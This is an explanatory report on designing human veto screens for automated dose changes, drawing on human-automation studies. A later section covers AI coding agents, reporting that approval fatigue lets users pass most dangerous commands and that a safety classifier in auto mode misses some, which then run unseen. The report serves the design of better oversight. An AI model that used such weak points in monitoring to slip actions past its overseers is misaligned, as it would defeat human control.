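Along with the new dose, a veto screen can show the pharmacist how confident the software is in the change, or it can show the software's reasons, which are the laboratory results it used and the adjustment it made for each. Either could expose a mistake, but in most experiments, showing confidence has made people more or less willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it, and showing reasons has mainly stopped people from rejecting good advice.

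### Pilots and icing

The most encouraging result for confidence displays comes from aviation, where ice can make an aircraft stall. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in which two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and respond to ice. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw a graph of the aid's confidence as it changed during the flight.

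Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and they more often reversed their first response when it wasn't working. Those reversals may explain part of the benefit, but operators with a veto have less chance to make them, because the veto window closes before anyone sees the effect of the new dose.

Many pilots who saw the graph rejected the advice whenever confidence was low. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) point out in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that these pilots also rejected some correct advice. They report that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low, so rejecting low-confidence advice was still a good rule, correct three times in four.

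In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two ways of presenting the advice itself. They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches, nine with no aid, nine with a status display that described the icing, and nine with a command display that gave an instruction. Pilots with either display did better than unaided pilots when the display was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice did the most harm when it was a command and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. The groups were small, but the result makes sense because a pilot can compare a description of the ice with how the aircraft is flying, while a bare instruction gives her little to compare.

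A veto screen has to announce an action, so it resembles a command display, but it can also show the status. If "blood pressure 88/50 and falling" appears above the new infusion rate, a pharmacist who has just heard that the patient's cuff slipped can see at once that the software is reacting to a false reading.

### An accurate label that did not help

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's own experiment tested confidence and reasons together, in a task much closer to a veto. In it, 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle. These criteria had different weights in each mission, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. An aid recommended one vehicle, and the students either accepted it or chose the other.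 They then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

The aid was right in 75% of missions. For 67 of the students, it also labeled each recommendation "somewhat confident" or "highly confident", which they learned in training meant 60% and 90% confidence. The labels were perfectly calibrated. In each block of 100 missions, 50 recommendations were labeled "somewhat confident", of which 20 were wrong, and 50 were labeled "highly confident", of which 5 were wrong.

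The students were capable of catching the aid's mistakes. During practice missions without the aid, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, so they were better at the task than it was.

In the table, a positive c means participants leaned towards accepting the aid's advice, and times are for correct decisions only. The transparency rows include both groups of students.

| | Catch rate | False veto rate | d′ | c | Seconds |
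|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without confidence labels | 73% | 12% | 1.99 | 0.31 | 11.3 |
| Group with confidence labels | 72% | 11% | 1.98 | 0.33 | 11.1 |
| – missions marked "somewhat confident" | 74% | 13% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 12.0 |
| – missions marked "highly confident" | 64% | 9% | 1.80 | 0.53 | 10.3 |
| Low transparency | 72% | 14% | 1.81 | 0.25 | 11.7 |
| High transparency | 73% | 9% | 2.15 | 0.39 | 10.7 |

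The two groups performed almost identically, although the students did use the labels. When the label showed high confidence, they decided faster, accepted more of the aid's good advice and caught fewer of its mistakes. Their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two labels.

The comparison between labels is slightly biased against the "highly confident" missions, because each student saw only five mistakes with that label per block. To avoid infinite values of z, the researchers counted five catches out of five as 90%, but 20 out of 20 as 97.5%, which probably lowered the measured d′ for the "highly confident" missions. The comparison between groups uses all 25 mistakes per block, so it doesn't have this problem, and it also shows no benefit.

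### Why the label made no difference

An accurate label can fail to help if it doesn't change what the operator should do. For the students, accepting a wrong recommendation and vetoing a right one counted equally, so their veto threshold was 50%. A recommendation with 60% confidence has a 40% chance of being wrong, below that threshold. Someone who went by the labels alone would have accepted every recommendation and been right 75% of the time, the same as without labels. In the icing experiment, low-confidence advice had a 75% chance of being wrong, so the display did change the best decision.

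The label could still have helped by showing people which decisions to check. Suppose the pharmacist has 100 changes with the same labels and time to check only 50 of them. If she picks at random, she will check about 12 or 13 of the 25 wrong ones. If she picks the 50 marked "somewhat confident", she will check 20 of the wrong ones. But the students had enough time for every mission and could not use time saved on one mission to study another.

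Other results fit this explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms that were either on or off. People in those experiments also had a second task without help, on which they could use the time they saved. Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots gave people only one task, and also found no benefit from graded confidence.

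Operators can also legitimately use a label to decide how strong the contrary evidence should be before they reject an action. They can reasonably want better evidence against advice that is right 90% of the time than against advice that is right 60% of the time. But the possible gain is small. Under the standard signal detection model, a person with a d′ of 1.9 who adjusted perfectly to these labels would raise their accuracy from 86.4% to 88.0%, and would catch only about 42% of the mistakes marked "highly confident". If accepting a wrong action is as bad as rejecting a right one, the students were therefore right to become less suspicious, and could have become even less so.

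The same shift could be dangerous for the pharmacist. Given the harms assumed earlier, she should still carefully check a change that has a 10% chance of being wrong, even though it would be labeled "highly confident".

### When confidence improves accuracy

Information about uncertainty made people more accurate in several experiments, including one by Marusich and colleagues that used census, credit and student records. But greater accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

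In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (2023), Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Participants chose from six names, first on their own and then with an AI's ranking of the names. About half also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each name. They were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking.

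The AI's top suggestion was right for 59% of the photographs, so both groups would have done better on average by always choosing it. The probabilities may just have persuaded people to follow the AI more closely. Scores also varied less in the group with probabilities, as one would expect if more people were copying the AI. Following the AI more closely helps someone who wants to name a plant, but it wouldn't help an overseer catch the AI's errors.

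When participants saw the probabilities, those who said they knew a lot about animals became less sure of their answers, and those who said they knew little became more sure. The gain in accuracy didn't depend on how much they said they knew. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, which found that uncertainty information improves accuracy only when users have knowledge that complements the AI's. This is probably the best reason to expect such information to help a pharmacist more than an online volunteer.

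The quality of the AI matters too. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify noisy images, first alone and then with advice from one of three AIs. Some saw only the AI's best guess, while others saw its confidence in each of the 16 possible answers, shown in shades of green.

When the AI was better than people, the confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% and lowered the odds of people switching from their first answer by 30%. When the AI was worse than people, the confidence display lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23% and raised the odds of switching by 56%. When the AI was about as good as people, the display had no significant effect on accuracy, though people switched more often.

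The worst AI was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't show which fault caused the harm. The coloured display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which may have helped people who already suspected that its best guess was wrong.

### What reasons add

In the vehicle experiment, showing reasons helped more than showing confidence. With low transparency, students saw only how much weight the aid gave to each quality. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle the aid rated best on each quality, and bar charts of how it had calculated the scores. If the aid had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the chart had no rain symbol. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the chart showed the wrong number.

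Some of these errors were too small to affect the recommendation, so students who spotted one had to judge whether it mattered before rejecting the advice. A pharmacist would have to do the same if the software had used a slightly outdated value for a patient's weight.

High transparency raised d′, a measure of how well students told mistakes from correct decisions, from 1.81 to 2.15. Students also decided about a second faster and reported a lower workload. But they caught almost the same share of mistakes. Nearly all of the improvement in d′ came from students vetoing fewer correct decisions, 9% instead of 14%.

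This happened because the reasons also made students more inclined to agree, raising c from 0.25 to 0.39. If c had stayed at 0.25, a d′ of 2.15 would have given a catch rate of about 80%. The students' results could satisfy a hospital that needs fewer blocked doses, but a hospital that needs to catch more errors would have to find a way to keep the extra detail from making operators more inclined to agree.

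Combining reasons with labels did no better. With either level of transparency, the confidence label only changed how readily students agreed with the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that a "somewhat confident" label might prompt students to study the charts more closely, and so to catch more errors and accept more good advice, but they found no sign of this.

Later work supports the general pattern. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with the same kind of task. Higher transparency improved sensitivity, speed, workload and trust, and made people accept more good advice, but did not significantly improve the catch rate. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a broader meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation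 and also made them depend on it more.

There are exceptions in both directions. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that more transparency lowered both the catch rate and sensitivity. Gegoff and colleagues found in 2023 that transparency raised the catch rate when people knew the aid was less reliable, but did not stop them from accepting too much wrong advice from a more reliable one. A hospital would probably use a veto only for software that is nearly always right, and the evidence that reasons help is weakest for such software.

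### More agreement and less checking

Professional pilots also check less when they see more of a system's reasoning. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground dispatchers and find alternative airports for six aircraft at a time (*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, 2016). A NASA program recommended an airport for each aircraft. It gave either no explanation, the probability of landing on the first attempt, or that probability plus reasons, such as the weather on the approach.

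When the program was more transparent, the pilots trusted it more, looked less often at the weather reports and charts behind its recommendation, and accepted the recommendation more often. But the recommendation was always the best option by the program's own risk calculation, so the experiment can't show whether the pilots would have noticed a bad one.

Half of the aircraft had only a 40 to 65% chance of landing on the first attempt, even at the best airport. The pilots checked these recommendations more and looked at more alternatives, although every alternative was worse. A low probability of success does not make an action wrong if all the other options are riskier. The pharmacist could make a similar mistake if her screen showed the risk of the new dose without the risk of keeping the old one.

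Operators can sometimes check less without harm. If the reasons on the screen contain everything the patient's chart would reveal, opening the chart wastes time. But the reasons can include only information the software used, so they leave out anything it didn't use, such as a nurse's remark.

### Higher stakes, instructions and details on request

People may check advice more carefully when a mistake would cost them more. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose vehicles for missions with high or low financial stakes. They could pay to check an automated aid's advice with a calculator. When the stakes were high, they paid for the calculator more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but their workload was also higher.

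Transparency reduced some of this care. People with a more transparent aid used the calculator less and no longer took extra time over high-stakes decisions, and their decisions were no more accurate.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues did not find the same effect of stakes. In the first of their two experiments, 73 students saw "High" in red or "Low" in blue before each mission, and a wrong choice on a high-stakes mission cost them more of their bonus. The stakes changed neither their accuracy nor how often they asked to see the aid's reasoning. This may be because Loft and colleagues' participants had a calculator as an independent check, whereas the students could only ask for more detail from the aid they were checking. The evidence supports showing the possible harm beside a dose change, but a hospital shouldn't count on a red warning to make people careful.

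Those two experiments mainly tested whether people use reasons better when they ask for them. The researchers expected students who chose to open the details to read them more thoroughly. Students opened them in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, which had 88 students. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never opened them, although doing so took no extra time and barely cluttered the screen.

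Letting students choose whether to see the details did not improve accuracy compared with always or never showing them. But in these experiments, the details did not significantly raise sensitivity even when students always saw them, so there was little benefit for the choice to increase.

Students in the first experiment opened the details mainly when a mission looked difficult. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. This is sensible when most mistakes occur in difficult cases, but a "Show reasons" button would not help operators catch a wrong dose that looks routine. The two or three facts most likely to expose an error should therefore be visible from the start.

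Telling people to be careful hasn't worked either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants in a similar vehicle task received a message to take their time and check the display carefully when they were trusting the aid too much or too little. The messages did not make them more accurate, but greater transparency did. An operator told to slow down still doesn't know where to look, and a thirty-second window leaves her little time to do so.

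### Marking doubt inside an answer

A language model's explanation of a dose may contain a dozen statements, some much less reliable than others. In an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw a single bar for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. A fourth saw the words of the answer shaded red according to how uncertain the model was when it generated them.

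The catch rates and false veto rates below come from the shares of wrong and right answers that people accepted.

| Where the doubt appeared | Catch rate | False veto rate | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 48% | 17% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 45% | 23% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 48% | 18% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 43% | 11% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Marking individual words made them agree with the AI more often overall (73% of the time, compared with 67% without marks). Marking the whole answer or each argument made people less sure of their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.

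Shading every doubtful word may have backfired because the unshaded words then looked safe. A model can also be uncertain about a word because of style, so the red shading doesn't always mark a doubtful fact. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, but opinions were divided. The model was also often confident when it was wrong, which a more detailed display could not correct. The same displays might help more with a better-calibrated model.

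It seems safer for a veto screen to mark only facts the pharmacist can check, such as "72 kg", and not words such as "moderate".

### Putting the evidence within reach

The raw evidence may be more useful than any explanation of it. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people's acceptance rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.0 whether or not they read an explanation. When participants reported the basis for a decision, they named the evidence 68% of the time and the AI's stated certainty 31% of the time.

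Participants also opened the documents unusually often. All but three of the 208 opened at least one, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to sources only 10 to 28% of the time. In this experiment, the documents opened beside the AI's verdict in the same window, which probably explains much of the difference. The task also centered on judging the AI.

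A pharmacist with thirty seconds has time to read a short row of laboratory values, but not two documents. If the values appear beside the proposed dose, she can compare them with what she knows about the patient without opening another screen.

### Separating chance from missing knowledge

Clinicians say they would want different help with uncertainty that comes from chance than with uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI that prescribes drugs, gave clinicians one scenario of each kind without naming the types. About 60% said the two called for fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have handled both the same way.

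When the doubt came from chance, 71% of clinicians wanted the system to summarize the competing options, and 15% wanted it to make no recommendation. When the doubt came from missing knowledge, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted no recommendation. Clinicians may not catch more errors with the display they prefer.

The distinction is also not always clear. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that popular definitions of the two types contradict each other. For example, a hospital that has no way to predict a patient's unusual response to a drug may count it as chance, while a hospital that could order a genetic test may count it as missing knowledge.

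The pharmacist doesn't need to settle that question. A line such as "New kidney result due in ten minutes" or "All results current; patients vary in their response" would show her whether waiting could help.

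## Which cases to raise, how long to wait and what silence means

The hospital also has to choose which dose changes to announce. Announcing every change would interrupt the pharmacist mostly for doses that are right, but any unannounced change goes ahead without a veto window.

### Setting the alert threshold

An alert threshold is the level of suspicion at which a system raises a case. The detector described earlier flags 90% of wrong changes and 10% of right ones, so its d′ is 2.56. On a ward where 50 of 1,000 changes are wrong, the standard signal detection model predicts the following results for three thresholds.

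| Threshold | Risk of a change exactly at the threshold | Wrong changes raised (of 50) | Right changes raised (of 950) | Share of raised changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3% | 48 | 218 | 18% |
| Middle | 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| High | 27% | 35 | 20 | 64% |

The low threshold matches the risk at which a careful check becomes worthwhile, given the harms assumed earlier. At that threshold, only 2 wrong changes go ahead without an alert, but more than four in five alerts are false. At the high threshold, most alerts are real, but 15 wrong changes go ahead without one.

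Frequent false alerts also weaken people's responses, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Suppose the pharmacist stops 36 of the 45 wrong changes raised at the middle threshold, or 80%. At the low threshold, she would have to stop 75% of the 48 wrong changes raised to match that. If the extra false alerts pushed her rate below 75%, the low threshold would let more errors through.

A fairly low alert threshold can still work well when most alerts are real. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) ran two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. In the first experiment, the alerting system made 10 misses and 10 false alerts for every 80 aircraft. In the second, it had a lower threshold and made 4 misses and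 16 false alerts.

The pilots with the lower threshold had a sensitivity (d′) of 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the others, and their steering errors were about 11% smaller. They probably steered better because they trusted the system's silence and looked at the traffic less. But Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain in sensitivity, and different pilots used each threshold. About 70% of the alerts at the lower threshold were real. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about extending the result to systems where well under half of alerts are real, as is the case for the low and middle thresholds on the ward.

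They also compared spoken alerts with a coloured border. Speech improved detection without harming the steering when alerts were less frequent, but seemed to disrupt the steering slightly when they were more frequent. A hospital could reserve sound for the highest-stakes changes.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has more than one threshold, so it can separate doubtful cases from clearly dangerous ones. Suppose the hospital sets thresholds at 1.3% and 17%, the risks at which the pharmacist's best choice changes. The same detector would then label 72 changes "stop", 39 of them wrong, and 194 changes "check", 9 of them wrong. If she followed the labels, the expected loss for all 1,000 changes would be about 140. With a single threshold, the lowest expected loss would be 190, achieved by setting the threshold at 5% and stopping every change it raises.

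People respond to graded alarms roughly as this calculation requires, at least in the laboratory. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), had 44 students work in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked the contents of 100 containers. For each container, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair it, using only the alarm. They lost two points each time they repaired a good container or ignored a faulty one.

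Each student used one of three alarm systems. All three raised the same number of containers but described them differently.

| System and message | Times shown | Share really faulty | Times students chose repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| On–off: "too high" | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage: "potentially too high" | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three-stage: "too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage: "potentially too high" | 34 | 18% | 1 |
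| Four-stage: "probably too high" | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage: "too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with the on–off alarm, and fewer still with four. This was because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers or do better at the orders. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students may have reduced the four stages to two by treating "potentially too high" as "ok". If so, an on–off alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

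The students were right to ignore an 18% risk because both mistakes carried equal penalties. The pharmacist should stop a change with that risk, because for her a wrong dose is much worse than a needless stop. If she learned to ignore "potentially wrong" as the students did, the graded alarm would make her catch fewer wrong doses. A label that names the action, such as "check", might be harder to dismiss.

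Other experiments found no benefit from grading alerts. Wickens and Colcombe tried an alert with a middle level for aircraft that were hard to judge. The middle level did not help pilots detect conflicts, and in the first experiment it made their steering slightly worse.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested whether the value of a graded aid depends on how reliable the system is. Participants had nine seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for banned items such as knives. An on–off aid labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe", and a graded aid added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when it was less certain. The aids were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

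People's sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two aids at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90%, they did significantly better with the on-off aid. With the graded aid, their sensitivity (d′) was 1.87, well below the 2.56 the aid achieved alone.

The study has only 18 valid datasets, six for each level of reliability, so one or two unusual people could have produced this pattern. The poor result at 90% is also hard to explain. In every 100 images, the graded aid gave an uncertain message for 16, and these contained 6 of its 10 errors. Someone who searched those 16 carefully and accepted the aid's answer for the rest should have made fewer errors than the aid. In interviews, people in the 70% group said they wanted the extra detail, but the experiment does not show that it helped them.

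Zhou also tried hiding every image that the aid judged safe. When the aid was 90% reliable, participants rated this arrangement highest for trust, although 3 of every 30 banned items were in the hidden images, where participants could not find them. Similarly, if a hospital announces only flagged changes, staff may miss harmful changes that were not flagged.

### When an expected alert does not appear

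Operators also draw conclusions from a system's silence. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch video from three to nine automated vehicles at once and call a remote driver for any that were stuck. When a vehicle stopped, a timer started and a message gave the reason, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". If the vehicle was still stationary after ten seconds, the border of its video usually turned amber, which meant that the stop would probably be short.

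The researchers left out the amber border during one long stop in each of four sessions. They expected people to miss more of the vehicles that needed help, but people called for help more often, whether or not the vehicle needed it.

The catch rate and the false veto rate both rose when the alert was missing. People were readier to step in, but not clearly better at telling which vehicles were stuck. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the amber border had reassured people that the vehicle knew its situation. But each person saw only four stops without the border. Each of these was also the last event for that vehicle, so growing impatience could have contributed.

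People were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the needless calls to a driver came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants could not see its progress and asked for updates. The vehicle's messages had the most influence. People called a driver 92% of the time when a vehicle sent a request for help, and did not call one 94% of the time when there was no request.

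Bogg and Birrell recommend a reassuring message when all is well and no message when the vehicle is unsure. That would be risky on a veto screen, because a blank space could also mean the connection has failed. A pharmacist who sees "Allergy check not completed" knows what is missing, but she may not notice if "Allergy check passed" doesn't appear.

### Stepping in too early or too late

Even a correct alert can come at the wrong time. Dekker and Woods gave four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher a scenario set in an imagined future system where aircraft chose their own routes. One aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it had started to climb. Its altitude reports stopped too, and rush-hour traffic was approaching. The group had to decide whether to take back control.

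One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would overload the controllers and might keep the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Taking control of only the nearest ones would have left two kinds of control in the same airspace. A general warning would have been vague, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end the group effectively left the problem to the pilots.

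Early on, the controllers could not tell which aircraft were in danger, so any intervention had to restrict many of them. If they waited, they would know which ones to redirect but have time to instruct only a few. The study involved six people discussing a static display with no firm time limit, so it shows how this dilemma arises but cannot establish how often it occurs.

According to Dekker and Woods, an automatic alert does not remove this dilemma, because designers typically set it to go off too early or too late. They recommend that the machine keep people informed about how hard it is working to stay on target. In the hospital, the screen could show that the software has raised the dose of a patient's blood-pressure drug four times in the past hour. That would give the pharmacist a reason to look at the chart before a fifth increase appeared with thirty seconds left to respond.

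Experience may not teach operators when to intervene either. Dekker and Woods expect a close call to make people intervene earlier for a while. But when people intervene early, they can't see whether they needed to, so they may drift back to waiting.

### A thirty-second veto in an experiment

Mitchell and colleagues tested a veto much like the pharmacist's in their 2005 drone experiment. Each participant supervised two half-hour missions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13. At the highest of four levels of automation, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired its weapon. The box showed the target, the action and a countdown, and let the operator cancel. At the other levels, a drone fired only when the operator told it to.

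At the veto level, the drones spent the least time waiting for the operator's attention. On the busier mission, people with a veto also scored significantly higher than those at the next level down. During each mission, however, headquarters withdrew some targets, and the operator then had to make sure no drone attacked them. Across all four levels, participants wrongly destroyed one withdrawn target on the calmer mission and seven on the busier one.

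People with a veto made more of these errors than people at the two middle levels, but people at the fully manual level made the most. None of these differences was significant. The experiment had 12 participants, three at each level, so it cannot show whether a veto leads to more wrong strikes.

The scoring also favoured speed. A wrong strike lost 45 points, the same as failing to hit an average target. Mitchell and colleagues point out that in reality a wrong strike would probably be far worse.

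Participants with a veto correctly cancelled an attack 13 times but used the countdown box in only 5 of those cases. In the other 8, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that people understood the situation well. Timing may also have contributed. The order to spare a target arrived before the box did, as a chat message with a sound, so someone who acted on it immediately did not need the box. The box showed the target, the action and the time left, so an operator who had forgotten the message would have seen no reason to cancel. A veto announcement should therefore include any known fact that counts against the action, such as a doctor's instruction to keep the old dose.

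Operators often failed to notice that a drone needed them. On the busier mission, this caused 72% of the drones' waiting time, while being busy with another drone caused 11%. Operators also took about 37 seconds on average to answer questions in the chat, longer than the veto window. Those questions had the lowest priority and some required calculation, but the delay gives some idea of how long a busy person may take to respond to a message on a screen.

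### Choosing the length of the window

A veto window has to be long enough for all five steps of a veto, from noticing the announcement to pressing the button. Suppose the hospital times the pharmacist on practice changes with no deadline and finds that she takes 16 seconds on average to complete all five steps, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Such times usually have a long tail of slow cases, so they are often modelled with a lognormal curve. If her times follow that curve, she would finish 61% of decisions within 16 seconds, 92% within 30 and 95% within 35.

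A window equal to the average time would cut off nearly four decisions in ten, so the hospital should start from a slow percentile, such as the 95th, which is 35 seconds here. It should time the whole sequence, because a person is rarely slow at every step of the same case, and adding up the 95th percentile of each step would give too long a window. It should also time the cases where she stops a wrong change separately, since finding a fault may take longer than finding none.

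A longer window also delays the right doses. Extending it from 30 to 35 seconds would let the pharmacist finish about another 3.4% of her checks. Under the losses assumed earlier, and ignoring her time, finishing a careful check on a change with a 5% risk lowers the expected loss from 0.95 to 0.285, a reduction of 0.665. The longer window therefore gains 0.034 × 0.665, or about 0.023 per change, which is about a fortieth of the harm from a needless stop. The extension is worthwhile if a five-second delay does less harm than that. It easily would for a routine fluid change, but might not for a drug given to a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

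### When windows overlap

These figures assume that the pharmacist can start on each change as soon as it appears. If another change is already waiting, part of the window passes before she looks at it. When announcements arrive at random and one person handles them in order, queueing theory gives the average wait as

$$\text{wait} = \frac{\lambda\,(m^2 + s^2)}{2\,(1 - \lambda m)},$$

where λ is the number of announcements per second, m is the average time for a decision and s is its standard deviation. With m = 16 and s = 10, the average wait is 4 seconds at one announcement a minute, 13 seconds at two and 45 seconds at three.

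If three changes arrived each minute, the pharmacist would be busy only 80% of the time, but the average change would wait longer than its window. In practice the queue would stay shorter than the formula predicts, because waiting changes go ahead unchecked when their windows close.

The software could avoid this by announcing changes one at a time and starting the next countdown only when the pharmacist has finished with the current one. This would delay some doses but give her a full window for each change. If several changes can't wait, the software should first show her the one with the highest risk relative to its threshold, rather than the oldest.

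The software should do this scheduling itself. In one condition of Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, the computer highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention and suggested ways to spread out the work. On the busier mission, people in this condition performed worst. They spent so long rearranging the schedule that they neglected drones that needed them immediately.

### What to do when nobody answers

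If the operator doesn't answer before the window closes, the system can proceed with the action, hold the current state, or take a smaller step that it can reverse. For example, an infusion pump could move halfway to the new rate and prompt the operator again after five minutes. Suppose, using invented figures, that this half-step causes a harm of 4 if the new dose is wrong, compared with 19 for the full change, and a harm of 0.3 if the new dose is right, because the patient gets the full benefit later. The expected losses are as follows, with the lowest in bold.

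| Probability that the change is wrong | Proceed | Hold | Half-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.19** | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.49** |
| 10% | 1.90 | 0.90 | **0.67** |
| 30% | 5.70 | **0.70** | 1.41 |

Proceeding is the best default when the risk is below about 2%, the half-step is best between about 2% and 15%, and holding is best above that, so one system can use different defaults for different changes. A change that the system holds until somebody answers needs approval rather than just the absence of a veto, so the pharmacist needs to see which rule applies. "Starts in 30 seconds unless stopped" is clearer than a countdown alone.

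Holding can also do harm. In the drone experiment, a drone without the veto system circled its target until the operator gave a command, and could miss its time slot. A partial step helps only if the system can undo it, so it can work for changing a pump's rate but not for giving an injection.

Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software, does not go ahead in some situations where nobody is there to answer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when a program starts the agent without choosing a permission setting, the agent is not permitted to take any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance, for example with a rule.

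Whatever the default, a missing answer should not count as agreement in the hospital's records. A "no objection" button would separate the changes the pharmacist reviewed from those she never saw. It would add an extra press each time, and she might start pressing it without reading the change.

### Permission requests from AI agents

Users of AI agents often approve requests without much thought. These agents have mostly relied on approval rather than veto, but they show what can happen when a system asks too often. Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

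Users approved 93% of these requests, according to company figures cited in Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* treats the 93% figure as evidence that human approval has stopped working as a safety check. The approval rate alone cannot prove this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

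Better evidence comes from a test reported by the software vendor Hyrax, in which human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during the session.

The testers probably had a little ability to recognize dangerous commands and a very strong leaning towards approval. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, which is about how often users refuse requests in general, their d′ (ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones) was about 0.8 and their c (leaning towards approval) was about 1.5. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different groups of people.

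Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual requests. The figure suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones, but it does not show that they caught dangerous plans, because some may have wanted a different approach. A hospital could try announcing a patient's insulin plan for the night instead of twenty separate rate changes.

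Anthropic responded by reducing the number of requests. In October 2025 it introduced sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted area of the computer where it can act more freely. This cut requests by 84% in internal use, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. In March 2026 it added auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and in August it made this the default for most individual and team plans. Enterprise customers still have to turn it on.

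Anthropic, which sells the product, reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The comparison depends on how many safe commands the classifier blocks as well as how many dangerous ones it catches, since a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands in the test, and in auto mode such commands would normally run without anyone seeing a request for approval.

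Making fewer requests probably helps, but the test suggests it is not enough. The testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, before dozens of requests could tire them.

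## Testing a veto display before and during use

Hyrax reported a test of Claude Code in which someone already knew which commands were dangerous, so the test showed what approval rates could not. A hospital needs the same kind of test for its veto screen.

### Liking, confidence, understanding and stopping

The hospital could ask its pharmacists whether they like a display and how confident they feel in their decisions, test whether they can explain what the display means, or count which dose changes they stop. Only the last measures what a veto is for, and a display can do well on one test and badly on another.

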